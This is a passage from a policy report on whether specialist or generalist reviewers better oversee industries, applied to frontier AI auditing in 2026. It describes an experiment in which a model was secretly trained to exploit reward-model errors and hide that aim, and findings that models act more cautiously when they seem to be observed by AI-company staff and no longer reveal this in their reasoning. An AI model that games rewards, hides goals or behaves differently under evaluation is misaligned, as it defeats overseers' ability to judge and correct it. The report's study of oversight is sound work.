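The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a specialist regulator that employs many engineers, yet it became dependent on Boeing. American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to check on the agency's behalf that a new aircraft meets safety rules. Boeing paid the employees who did this work on the 737 MAX and chose many of them.

Boeing had added software called MCAS to the MAX. The software could automatically push the plane's nose down. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and a false reading could activate it repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

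The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had approved the plane. Their Joint Authorities Technical Review, published in October 2019, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's safety work was adequate. During development, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the plane's tail much further than first planned. Some FAA staff knew about this, but separate groups each received only fragments of the information, and nobody put the fragments together. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 people, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the program that certified planes on the FAA's behalf.

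A House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot called the result "catastrophic." The report also found that in 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training, and decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorized to represent the FAA agreed. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

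These employees were probably the best-informed reviewers anywhere, but their careers depended on the company they were reviewing. The FAA's specialists were more independent but often didn't know what to ask. On other safety questions they did know what to ask, but the House report describes FAA managers overruling them after Boeing objected. More technical staff would therefore have helped only if the managers had been willing to listen to them.

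Together, the Boeing case and Fukushima suggest that knowledge of the particular system matters most. An aviation engineer who has not seen how a piece of software behaves may depend on Boeing almost as much as a rotating civil servant depends on a utility, though the engineer is still more likely to recognize an incomplete answer. Carrigan and Poole add that expertise can make an agency more independent, because knowing more than others gives it authority over them.

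### Too much information

Boeing withheld facts, but a company can also keep outsiders from understanding an issue by giving them too much information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) calls this "information capture." When an American agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must respond to significant comments or risk losing in court. Companies that may sue later have good reason to raise every possible objection, and nothing limits how much they can submit. Agency staff must then work through thousands of pages, many of which make sense only to people who already know the field.

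Legal reformers designed these procedures to open up government, but Wagner explains that the volume of information can leave decisions obscure to everyone except well-informed insiders. Consumer and environmental groups with a few staff members drop out first. A company's lawyers may leave nothing out just to protect their client, without conspiring to exclude anyone, but the company still gains more control over the result because fewer people remain who can contradict it.

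Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters later tested part of this argument using 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its proposals, industry groups had about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. At OIRA, industry participants outnumbered those from public interest groups by a little over five to one. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but it gives some support to Livermore and Revesz's claim that a specialized agency is more exposed to the industry it regulates.

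Generalists are especially vulnerable to being sent too much technical material. A specialist can often tell which twenty pages matter, but a generalist may have to ask whoever sent the material. A short summary is easier to review, but its writer decides what to leave out. If the company writes it, the generalist may feel better informed despite seeing less of the evidence.

### Where breadth helps

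Covering many industries reduces a reviewer's need to keep any one of them happy, and it brings in people who don't share that industry's assumptions. Both protect against gradual capture through friendly relationships. These protections are much weaker when every company under review wants the same thing, or when a company can appeal to the reviewer's boss. Broad coverage also doesn't help a reviewer judge evidence that only the company understands.

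A large audit firm can give up one AI company's fees more easily than a small laboratory can, as long as its AI team's pay and promotions don't depend on that client. The firm may therefore be more willing to report a failed safety test, but it could still mistake an easy test for a hard one.

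## When does a reviewer's knowledge outweigh its bias?

A specialist's knowledge is worth having if it prevents more error than the specialist's bias adds. Nobody measured either amount at Fukushima or Boeing, but economists have measured both in medical research, where committees of specialists make thousands of similar decisions.

### Grant reviewers and their own fields

Committees of working scientists score grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH funds applications almost entirely in order of score until the money runs out. A scientist who works on the same problem as an applicant should judge the application better, but may also want that line of research to get the money. Li measured both effects in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). A 2013 draft of the paper describes the method in detail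 and covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more, so simply comparing applicants by their number of close reviewers would confuse merit with favoritism. Each committee, though, has permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who come in as needed. The two groups have similar research records, but permanent members have more influence, partly because they write far more of the initial assessments. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. If two applicants each had one close reviewer, and only the first applicant's was permanent, the first had a more influential reader but was probably no better a scientist.

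Li also needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. These grants require strong preliminary results, so applicants often publish the proposed work even without the grant. Li found the papers each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations those papers later received.

With these measures, Li could separate bias from knowledge by comparing applicants close to a permanent reviewer with everyone else. If reviewers simply favor their own field, the close applicants will have a better chance of funding at every level of quality. If reviewers know more about the work, quality will affect the close applicants' chances more, because reviewers will help strong applications and hurt weak ones.

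Each additional close permanent reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.5 percentage points through bias alone, from an average of about 21 percent. Improving the application's quality by about a quarter of a standard deviation would have raised it as much. But committees also judged close applicants more accurately. If an application's papers later earned 100 more citations, its chance of funding was 0.67 percentage points higher when the applicant had no close permanent reviewer and 1.09 points higher when the applicant had one.

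To compare the two effects, Li recalculated the committees' decisions as if permanent reviewers had treated applicants whose work was close to their own like any others. This removed both the favoritism and the extra knowledge. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 percent fewer publications and citations. Knowledge therefore slightly outweighed bias. In the published article, Li describes the benefits of expertise as "weakly" dominating the costs.

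Differences among committees were larger. At the median committee, a one-standard-deviation improvement in quality raised the chance of funding by 6.3 percent, or 4.7 percent when Li removed the effects of closeness. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to get funding. Some of those committees may have had other aims, such as supporting new investigators.

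Li's measure of quality also depends on the opinions of other scientists. If a whole field overrates one approach, its members will fund that approach and then cite the results, so their shared mistake will look like knowledge. Bias may also do harm more slowly. Li told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect unfair treatment may put less work into their research and applications.

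The NIH result doesn't transfer directly to a choice between an AI laboratory and an audit firm. Everyone on these committees was a biomedical scientist, so Li was comparing close specialists with slightly more distant ones. Replacing them with people from outside biomedicine would probably have lost more knowledge. The NIH also bars reviewers from judging their coauthors, colleagues and former students. The bias that Li measured was mostly reviewers' preference for research like their own, which may be much weaker than an audit firm's wish to keep a paying client.

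### When experts are harsher

Specialists don't always favor their own field. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without the applicants' names. The experimenters measured how far each proposal was from an evaluator's field by comparing the standard subject keywords for the proposal with those for the evaluator's publications.

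Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Scores differed by about one point between the closest and most distant pairings, and nearly all evaluators showed this tendency. Boudreau and colleagues considered whether evaluators were marking down competitors. If so, evaluators should have been especially hard on proposals that were both close to their own work and highly original, but they weren't. The researchers think it more likely that experts notice problems that other people miss.

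This seems to contradict Li's finding, but the two studies measured closeness differently. A reviewer who has cited an applicant has usually found her work useful, whereas someone who publishes on the same subject may think her whole approach is wrong. Boudreau and colleagues also point out that the NIH reviewers knew whose applications they were reading and discussed them as a group, both of which make Li's result hard to interpret. Together, the studies suggest that specialists are hard on work in their field when they don't know whose it is, and more generous when they know and value the applicant. This matters for AI evaluators because they always know which company built the model.

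Nobody knows whether the harsher scores were more accurate, because the researchers had no measure of the proposals' true quality. The experts might have noticed fatal flaws or given too much weight to small ones. But the choice of evaluators did matter, since ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores instead of all the evaluators' scores moved them by an average of about 32 places out of 150.

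Evaluators, including those who knew the subject well, also gave lower scores to the most original proposals. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not assign originality at random, but it is a reason to doubt that specialists will recognize a danger unlike those they already study.

Other evidence on reviewers is mixed. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) found that the seniority of the reviewer and the applicant could change how reviewers' expertise affects their scores. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little work on what causes reviewers' decisions.

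### Ties to one company or several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs, and many of these experts have financial ties to drug companies. Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) compared the votes of 1,379 committee members with their reported financial interests. Members whose only ties were to the company sponsoring the drug were more likely to vote in its favor. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias.

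An expert with several clients depends less on each one, as does an agency that oversees many industries. But a company may hire an expert because she already likes its drug, in which case she might have voted the same way without the money. A vote for approval also doesn't show bad judgment if the drug works. Pham-Kanter had only the votes and the members' financial interests, so could not compare decisions with later results as Li could.

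The size of the effect is uncertain. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, later told a conference that a financial tie to the sponsor may raise the chance of a favorable vote by 10 percentage points, depending on the type of tie (AJMC, *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*). A systematic review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, found mixed evidence about members' votes, with some studies showing no significant effect. The evidence was more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings, whose odds of testifying favorably were three to six times higher if they had financial ties.

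Members without scientific expertise can have conflicts too. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, and some of these representatives belong to advocacy groups that drug companies help fund. Kanter and Mankowitz point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026) that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of its scientists.

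These results suggest that a laboratory that reviews AI systems for several clients may be less biased than one that depends on a single company, though having several clients will help less if they all want lenient reviews.

### A simple model of panel error

A small model helps explain when a less biased panel will beat a better-informed one. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose each reviewer estimates how risky an AI model is, and the panel reports the average. Mean squared error is the average of the squared gap between that figure and the true risk. Squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones. For a panel of similar reviewers:

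**mean squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]**

Here *n* is the number of reviewers, and *b* is the bias they all share, such as estimating the risk 2 points too low. The variance, σ², measures how widely each reviewer's remaining errors scatter. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely these errors match across reviewers, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if everyone makes the same mistake.

If the reviewers' errors are independent, the part in brackets is 1/n, because overestimates tend to cancel underestimates. If the errors have a correlation of 1, the part in brackets is 1 and additional reviewers don't help. Panel size never affects b², because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares.

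In this example, generalists have no bias but a variance of 9, so they are typically wrong by about 3 points in either direction. Specialists have a variance of 1, but their estimates average 2 points too low.

| Panel | From bias | From scatter | Mean squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One generalist | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| One specialist | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Three independent generalists | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Three independent specialists | 4 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
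| Three generalists relying on the company's account (ρ = 0.5) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A single specialist does better than a single generalist because the generalist's scatter causes more error than the specialist's bias. Panels of two would tie, with an error of 4.5. With three of each, the generalists do better because averaging removes two-thirds of their error. Averaging helps the specialists less, since they have little scatter to begin with and it doesn't reduce their bias.

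The specialists again do better if the generalists all rely on the company's account of its model, as Japan's nuclear regulators relied on the utilities. The generalists then tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging helps less. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a panel of generalists of any size would have a mean squared error of at least 4.5, slightly worse than three independent specialists. A correlation above about 0.22 is enough to make three generalists less accurate than the three specialists.

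Reviewers can also copy one another. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran an experiment on social influence with 247 medical school faculty members who were reviewing research proposals, and found that differences in how easily experts are influenced can bias a group's decision. Reviewers' errors will usually be more independent if they record their own estimates before they confer.

Mixed panels do even better in this example, assuming the specialists' errors are independent of the generalists'. One specialist and two independent generalists would have a mean squared error of 2.56, lower than that of three specialists or three generalists, because the generalists dilute the specialist's bias and the specialist reduces the scatter. If the two generalists relied on the company, the error would rise to 3.56. Replacing one of them with a second specialist would then lower it to 3.

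These results depend on the starting numbers. Li's study supports the assumption that close reviewers are better informed, but Boudreau and colleagues found that scores varied just as much among evaluators close to a subject as among distant ones. If the specialist's variance were more than 5, a single generalist would do better. The generalists might also be biased. In the experiments on bankruptcy judges, for example, an irrelevant number swayed specialists and generalists by about the same amount.

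Bias is also less harmful if the specialists don't share it. Two experts from rival schools may make opposite errors that partly cancel. But some biases are probably common to a whole field. *The Quality of Expertise* explains that people choose to study a question because they expect the work to be fruitful, so those who choose it tend to be too optimistic about its value. Evaluators who have spent years developing a safety test may similarly overestimate how much a good result proves.

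### What the model leaves out

In the model, the company's account is honest but may be wrong in either direction. A real company chooses what to disclose and has good reason to make its product look safe. If its account also made all three generalists underestimate the risk by 2 points, their mean squared error would rise from 6 to 10. The company could mislead specialists too, but it would need to hide the evidence more carefully.

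Reviewers may also choose what to report. Li analyzes the case of a well-informed reviewer who advises a committee but gains personally from approval. If the bias is small, the committee should follow the advice and accept an occasional bad decision. Above a certain level of bias, it should ignore the reviewer completely, which wastes the reviewer's knowledge. A knowledgeable AI evaluator would be similarly useless to a regulator that had good reason not to believe its reports.

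Mean squared error also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but missing a serious danger may do far more harm than delaying a safe model. Suppose a company may release a model only if a single reviewer's estimate of the risk is below a fixed limit. If the reviewers' errors follow a bell curve, the chances of a wrong decision are as follows.

| Reviewer | Mean squared error | Approves a model 1 point above the limit | Blocks a model 1 point below the limit |
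|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unbiased generalist | 9 | 37% | 37% |
| Specialist who estimates 2 points too low | 5 | 84% | 0.1% |
| Specialist who estimates 2 points too high | 5 | 0.1% | 84% |

Both specialists have a lower mean squared error than the generalist, but the lenient one usually approves the dangerous model. If missed dangers matter most, the generalist is safer than the lenient specialist. The harsh specialist would be safer still but would block many acceptable models. Reviewers who depend on one company are likely to be biased toward leniency, while the anonymous evaluators in the medical school experiment became harsher as they got closer to the subject. Whoever appoints a panel therefore needs to know both the direction and size of its bias.

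Measuring that bias requires knowing which judgments were correct, and in AI review we may never find out. Li had to wait for citations, which are an imperfect measure of good research. If an approved AI model causes no disaster, that may be because the reviewers were right, the safeguards worked, or nobody tried to misuse it. If reviewers block a model, nobody learns what it would have done.

Agreement among reviewers is a poor guide to their accuracy. The three specialists in the example would usually give estimates within a couple of points of one another, while the independent generalists would disagree about three times as much. Someone who saw only the estimates would probably trust the specialists more, but could not tell whether the specialists' estimates were all 2 points too low or all 20 points too low.

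## Who reviews frontier AI now, and how does their position differ from a judge's?

Technical laboratories, government institutes, audit firms and committees of company directors each review part of frontier AI. In most cases, the company under review decides which outsiders to let in and what to show them.

### The reviewers of late 2026

The best-known evaluators are small organizations that cannot compel companies to give them access to a model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. It also reviews some companies' assessments of their own risks, though critics dispute how independent it is. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people supervising them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how models behave and builds tools for doing so.

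Britain and the United States also have their own technical staff. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models under voluntary agreements. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported in May that the US government would have early access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A draft presidential order would have given the government 90 days to review a model before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the order President Trump signed in June, after objections from industry, allows 30 days.

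Officials finished the framework for these reviews by August 1 but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that large AI companies heard about it at a White House meeting that month. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, uninvited companies could face an awkward choice about whether to join a process they had not seen.

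Assurance firms and boards of directors come from business rather than AI research. The European Union has its own regulator.

| Reviewer | Main skill | Who picks and pays | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce | Testing models | Companies choose whom to admit; donors, grants or fees pay | Anything from the public product to internal records, as the company allows |
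| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Testing models, with help from government experts on weapons and cyberattacks | Governments pay; companies agree to take part | Models before release, by agreement |
| Assurance firms such as Schellman | Checking controls and evidence | The company picks and pays | Records, staff and systems within an agreed scope |
| Board committees | Running and overseeing companies | The company | Reports from staff and auditors |
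| EU AI Office and its scientific panel | Law and policy, with scientists to advise | The EU | Documents and models, on demand |
| External evaluators under the EU's code of practice | Testing for particular dangers | The company usually picks and pays | What the company provides for the test |

These reviewers also do different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes several of the largest developers, distinguishes three in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An outsider can check the company's own work, test the model by different methods, or lend the company skills and staff it lacks. Outsiders who lend skills are closer to contractors than to reviewers, because they help produce the company's assessment rather than judge it.

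Reviewers can check the company's work in several ways. One is to rerun a test, usually one whose result was surprising or close to a danger threshold, which may show that a small change in wording alters the result. Another is to ask whether a test measures the right thing, since a quiz on viruses may measure knowledge of biology rather than the ability to make a weapon. A third is to trace the argument from the results to the decision to release the model. An auditor with no AI training could do some of the third job but would struggle with the first two.

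According to the forum's report, companies bring in outsiders at the times and in the depth most likely to produce useful results. The companies themselves judge when that is. The report also acknowledges that few organizations can do this work well, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. (The White House's December statements list SpaceX in place of xAI. Elon Musk runs both.) The two-page document sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino summarizes:

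1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
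4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Layers like these are standard in banking and other industries. They combine specialists and generalists, since the people running the controls will know far more about AI than most directors do. But each layer depends on the one below it for information, and only the third is outside the company.

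The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. It gave no dates, so the companies and the White House agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date applies to the auditors' work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the auditor has not started work.

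None of the six appears to have publicly named its auditor by early December. The Jerusalem Post's account of the meeting mentions no candidates.

The accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai worries that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm to examine a few controls and let customers take the favorable report as approval of the whole system. Another might hire the firm that helped design its controls. She wants assessors to disclose their business relationships, use defined criteria and submit to independent checks on their own work, as auditors in other fields already do.

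Combining technical and audit skill, as she recommends, would bring Schellman business, and established audit firms could most easily meet the rules she proposes. But she isn't alone in asking for combined expertise. Developers, who would pay for it, say in the Frontier Model Forum's report that people who rerun a safety test should understand both AI and the danger in question. Lawmakers in Illinois have also asked for both technical and audit skill.

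### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and audits begin in 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance.

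The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act, the auditor's competence had to include "experience employing or contracting with" people who have that expertise. A large audit firm could therefore qualify by bringing in a few specialists, and a laboratory would presumably have to learn auditing.

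That text also barred either side from having a financial interest in the other and banned payments that depended on the audit's results. It entitled auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, although the company could make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. The lead auditor had to sign a report that described the auditors' methods and disclosed their conflicts of interest.

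Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for each later one. Bad publicity may matter more than these penalties to companies of this size.

A company must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, but it chooses its own danger thresholds. An auditor could therefore correctly report that the company followed its framework even if the thresholds were far too high. Someone with technical knowledge is more likely to notice such a problem, but the auditor's main task under the law is to check whether the company complied, which generalists know how to do.

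### The EU's regulator and its outside experts

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only outside reviewer in the table that a company can neither choose nor refuse. Under the AI Act, the office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through an API or by more intrusive means such as access to source code. It can also hire independent experts to do this. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases, it can order a company to withdraw a model.

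A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office and can formally alert it to a danger. In the terms used for courts, the office is a partial specialist, since its lawyers and policy staff work on many kinds of AI and it consults outside experts when it needs deeper knowledge. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, which protects against industry capture but excludes many of the people who have worked on the newest models.

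Most leading developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which is a recognized way to show compliance with the act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, companies whose models pose the most serious risks use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip this step if a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception allows for the shortage of qualified evaluators, but it gives companies less reason to search hard.

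### Access or skill?

A 2025 experiment helps show how much a review depends on what the company lets reviewers see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere secretly gave a language model a bad aim and asked four teams of researchers to find it.

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. Reward models make mistakes, such as giving a recipe a higher score because it includes chocolate. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on documents describing many such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores rather than to give good answers.

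The four teams did not know any of this and had three days to investigate. Three of them could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They searched the data, tried to trick the model into revealing the aim, and used software that picks out recognizable concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim.

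All the teams were made up of capable researchers, so access probably made much of the difference. But only one team was restricted to conversation, and its failure could also be due to bad luck or a poor strategy. The training data also contained documents about the mistakes the model was exploiting, which were in effect a clue planted by the experimenters. A real model that developed a bad goal by accident may have no such documents in its training data.

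No team of auditors without AI training took part, so the experiment can't show how useful full access would be to a generalist. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, doubts that documents alone are much help to any auditor. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people who can explain what the records mean. He also wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, which few organizations could afford.

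In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outsiders something close to this. Embedded evaluators would work inside AI companies with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams, and could publish their findings. That would address the fourth team's problem. But they would also see the staff every day, and Chiodo expects the two groups to become friends.

### No opponent and no appeal

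Most judges in the earlier evidence heard from two sides. In AI review, the company explains its model and nobody speaks for the people the model might harm. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which heard only the government's side, is therefore a closer comparison than the patent or bankruptcy courts.

The lack of an opponent also makes the finding that experienced patent judges were harder on patent owners less reassuring. Those judges may have learned the weaknesses in owners' arguments from the accused companies' lawyers, and an evaluator who spends years with AI companies has no opposing side to learn from.

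An evaluator can collect evidence, which a judge mostly can't do. If a company reports that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, the evaluator can test this by asking the model for help with one. A technical specialist therefore depends less on the reviewed party than a judge does, which is probably the best reason to expect specialization to be more useful in AI than in law. An audit firm without technical staff gets little of this advantage.

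However, the model may behave differently in a test than it does elsewhere. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, to users who seemed to work at AI companies. If models treat evaluators similarly, a test will make them look more careful than they are with the public. Chiodo would address this by sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples of real use can't reveal a problem before it happens.

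It also matters whether reviewers start from the company's conclusions or from their own tests, because the first answer they see can anchor their judgment. A reviewer checking the company's work usually sees the company's answer first. One who uses different methods can at least record an independent estimate before seeing it.

The losing side can appeal when a judge gets something wrong, but nobody can appeal an evaluator's favorable report, since the only party to the review is happy with it. The company may contest an unfavorable report by disputing the methods or hiring another evaluator. Even in Europe, where companies can challenge the Commission's fines in court, someone harmed by an overly generous evaluation would find it much harder to bring a case. US immigration appeals have the same imbalance.

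Most judges also publish their reasons. AI review is more public than the surveillance court's work but much less public than patent law. Evaluators have published many of their results, and Illinois will require redacted audit reports. The accord's four layers, however, include reports to the board but none to the public. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact sensitive or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also runs a consultancy, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

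The finding that drift goes unnoticed when reasons stay secret therefore applies strongly to frontier AI review. The lack of competing courts is less of a problem here for now, because several laboratories and two government institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions.

### Hired by the company under review

Federal judges have secure jobs, but an AI company can replace its auditor after a single report. Illinois prohibits payment that depends on an audit's results, but the engrossed bill set no minimum term for auditors and did not bar companies from dismissing them over an unfavorable report. The prospect of next year's contract can therefore still give an auditor some financial incentive to report favorably.

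Government reviewers have steadier pay, but politicians can still change their orders. The US agreements for early access to models, made under the Biden administration, had to be renegotiated under Trump.

Most courts assign cases to judges at random, at least in principle, but AI companies choose their own auditors. The evidence from East Texas and securities arbitration therefore applies even more strongly to AI. It applies least to the EU's AI Office, which companies can't replace with a friendlier regulator.

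Some developers want common standards for the people they hire. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set rules for testing models before release and certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies hope to start it by early 2027 without government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight, but the draft order for it didn't win enough support inside the administration.

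The model for this body is FINRA, whose arbitrators came to favor the brokerage firms that selected them. FINRA also licenses brokers and polices their conduct, which the arbitration studies did not examine, and it answers to a federal agency. Certification could exclude unqualified auditors, but it would not stop a company from picking the most lenient qualified one. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a different approach in California, a state registry of AI auditors.

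A court's decision also binds the parties, whereas most AI reviewers can only advise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would make CAISI's evaluations mandatory but give the agency no power to block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so the requirement would have little effect unless the agency had enough staff to finish on time. Some people planning the industry's standards body already doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

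Reviewers can face pressure even when a company is free to ignore their reports. A favorable report is valuable to a company facing worried customers and lawmakers, and a reviewer with no legal right to see a model must stay on good terms with the company to see the next one. Whereas an immigration judge fears removal by a superior, a voluntary evaluator can lose access if the company just stops asking for evaluations.

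### A handful of companies and a moving target

AI reviewers deal with far fewer parties than courts do. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that a government could assess so few itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. A private assessor that reviews only frontier AI would lose a fifth of its market if it lost one of five possible clients, so having several clients protects it only weakly.

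Bias will also be hard to detect because there will be so few audits. Egan and colleagues looked for arbitrators' bias in 4,699 disputes. If the accord's six signatories each had one audit a year, it would take nearly 800 years to collect that many. Anyone who suspects an AI auditor of leniency will have to examine the individual reports, which takes the same scarce expertise that made the auditor necessary.

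Specialist judges gained their clearest advantage from a steady flow of similar cases. This benefit is weaker for auditors because there are only half a dozen annual audits. Evaluators may still benefit, since they can run similar tests on each new model and get much more practice.

Experience also goes out of date faster in AI than in law. A bankruptcy judge needs about four years to learn to run large cases, but the law changes slowly enough that she can use that knowledge for the rest of her career. ChatGPT came out only four years ago, in late 2022. Steinhardt told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognized the person they were talking to, but that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. An evaluator who had learned to look for such remarks would now find none, and might wrongly conclude that the model no longer recognized people.

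Questions about records and controls will apply to next year's models too, so an auditor's knowledge should stay useful longer than the technical tests, which may be outdated within the year. A generalist can keep asking those questions and rely on specialists to judge whether the tests still work.

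## Are today's AI evaluators independent of the companies they review?

The specialists who can tell whether a safety test still works often know the people who built the model. In September 2026, these ties led to a public dispute about METR, which had just investigated a serious incident at OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI safety.

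Some of the charges concerned individuals. One of the lead investigators of the OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials argued more generally that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

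The shortage is real, as even the developers' own Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, but it explains the ties without making them harmless. The critics have mostly documented that influence is possible, because an evaluator might want to please a company or might lose something by offending it. To prove influence, they would need to show that an evaluator softened or omitted a finding for the company's sake.

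### Donations, credits and shares

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and companies charge customers by the token. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credit to investigate one incident.

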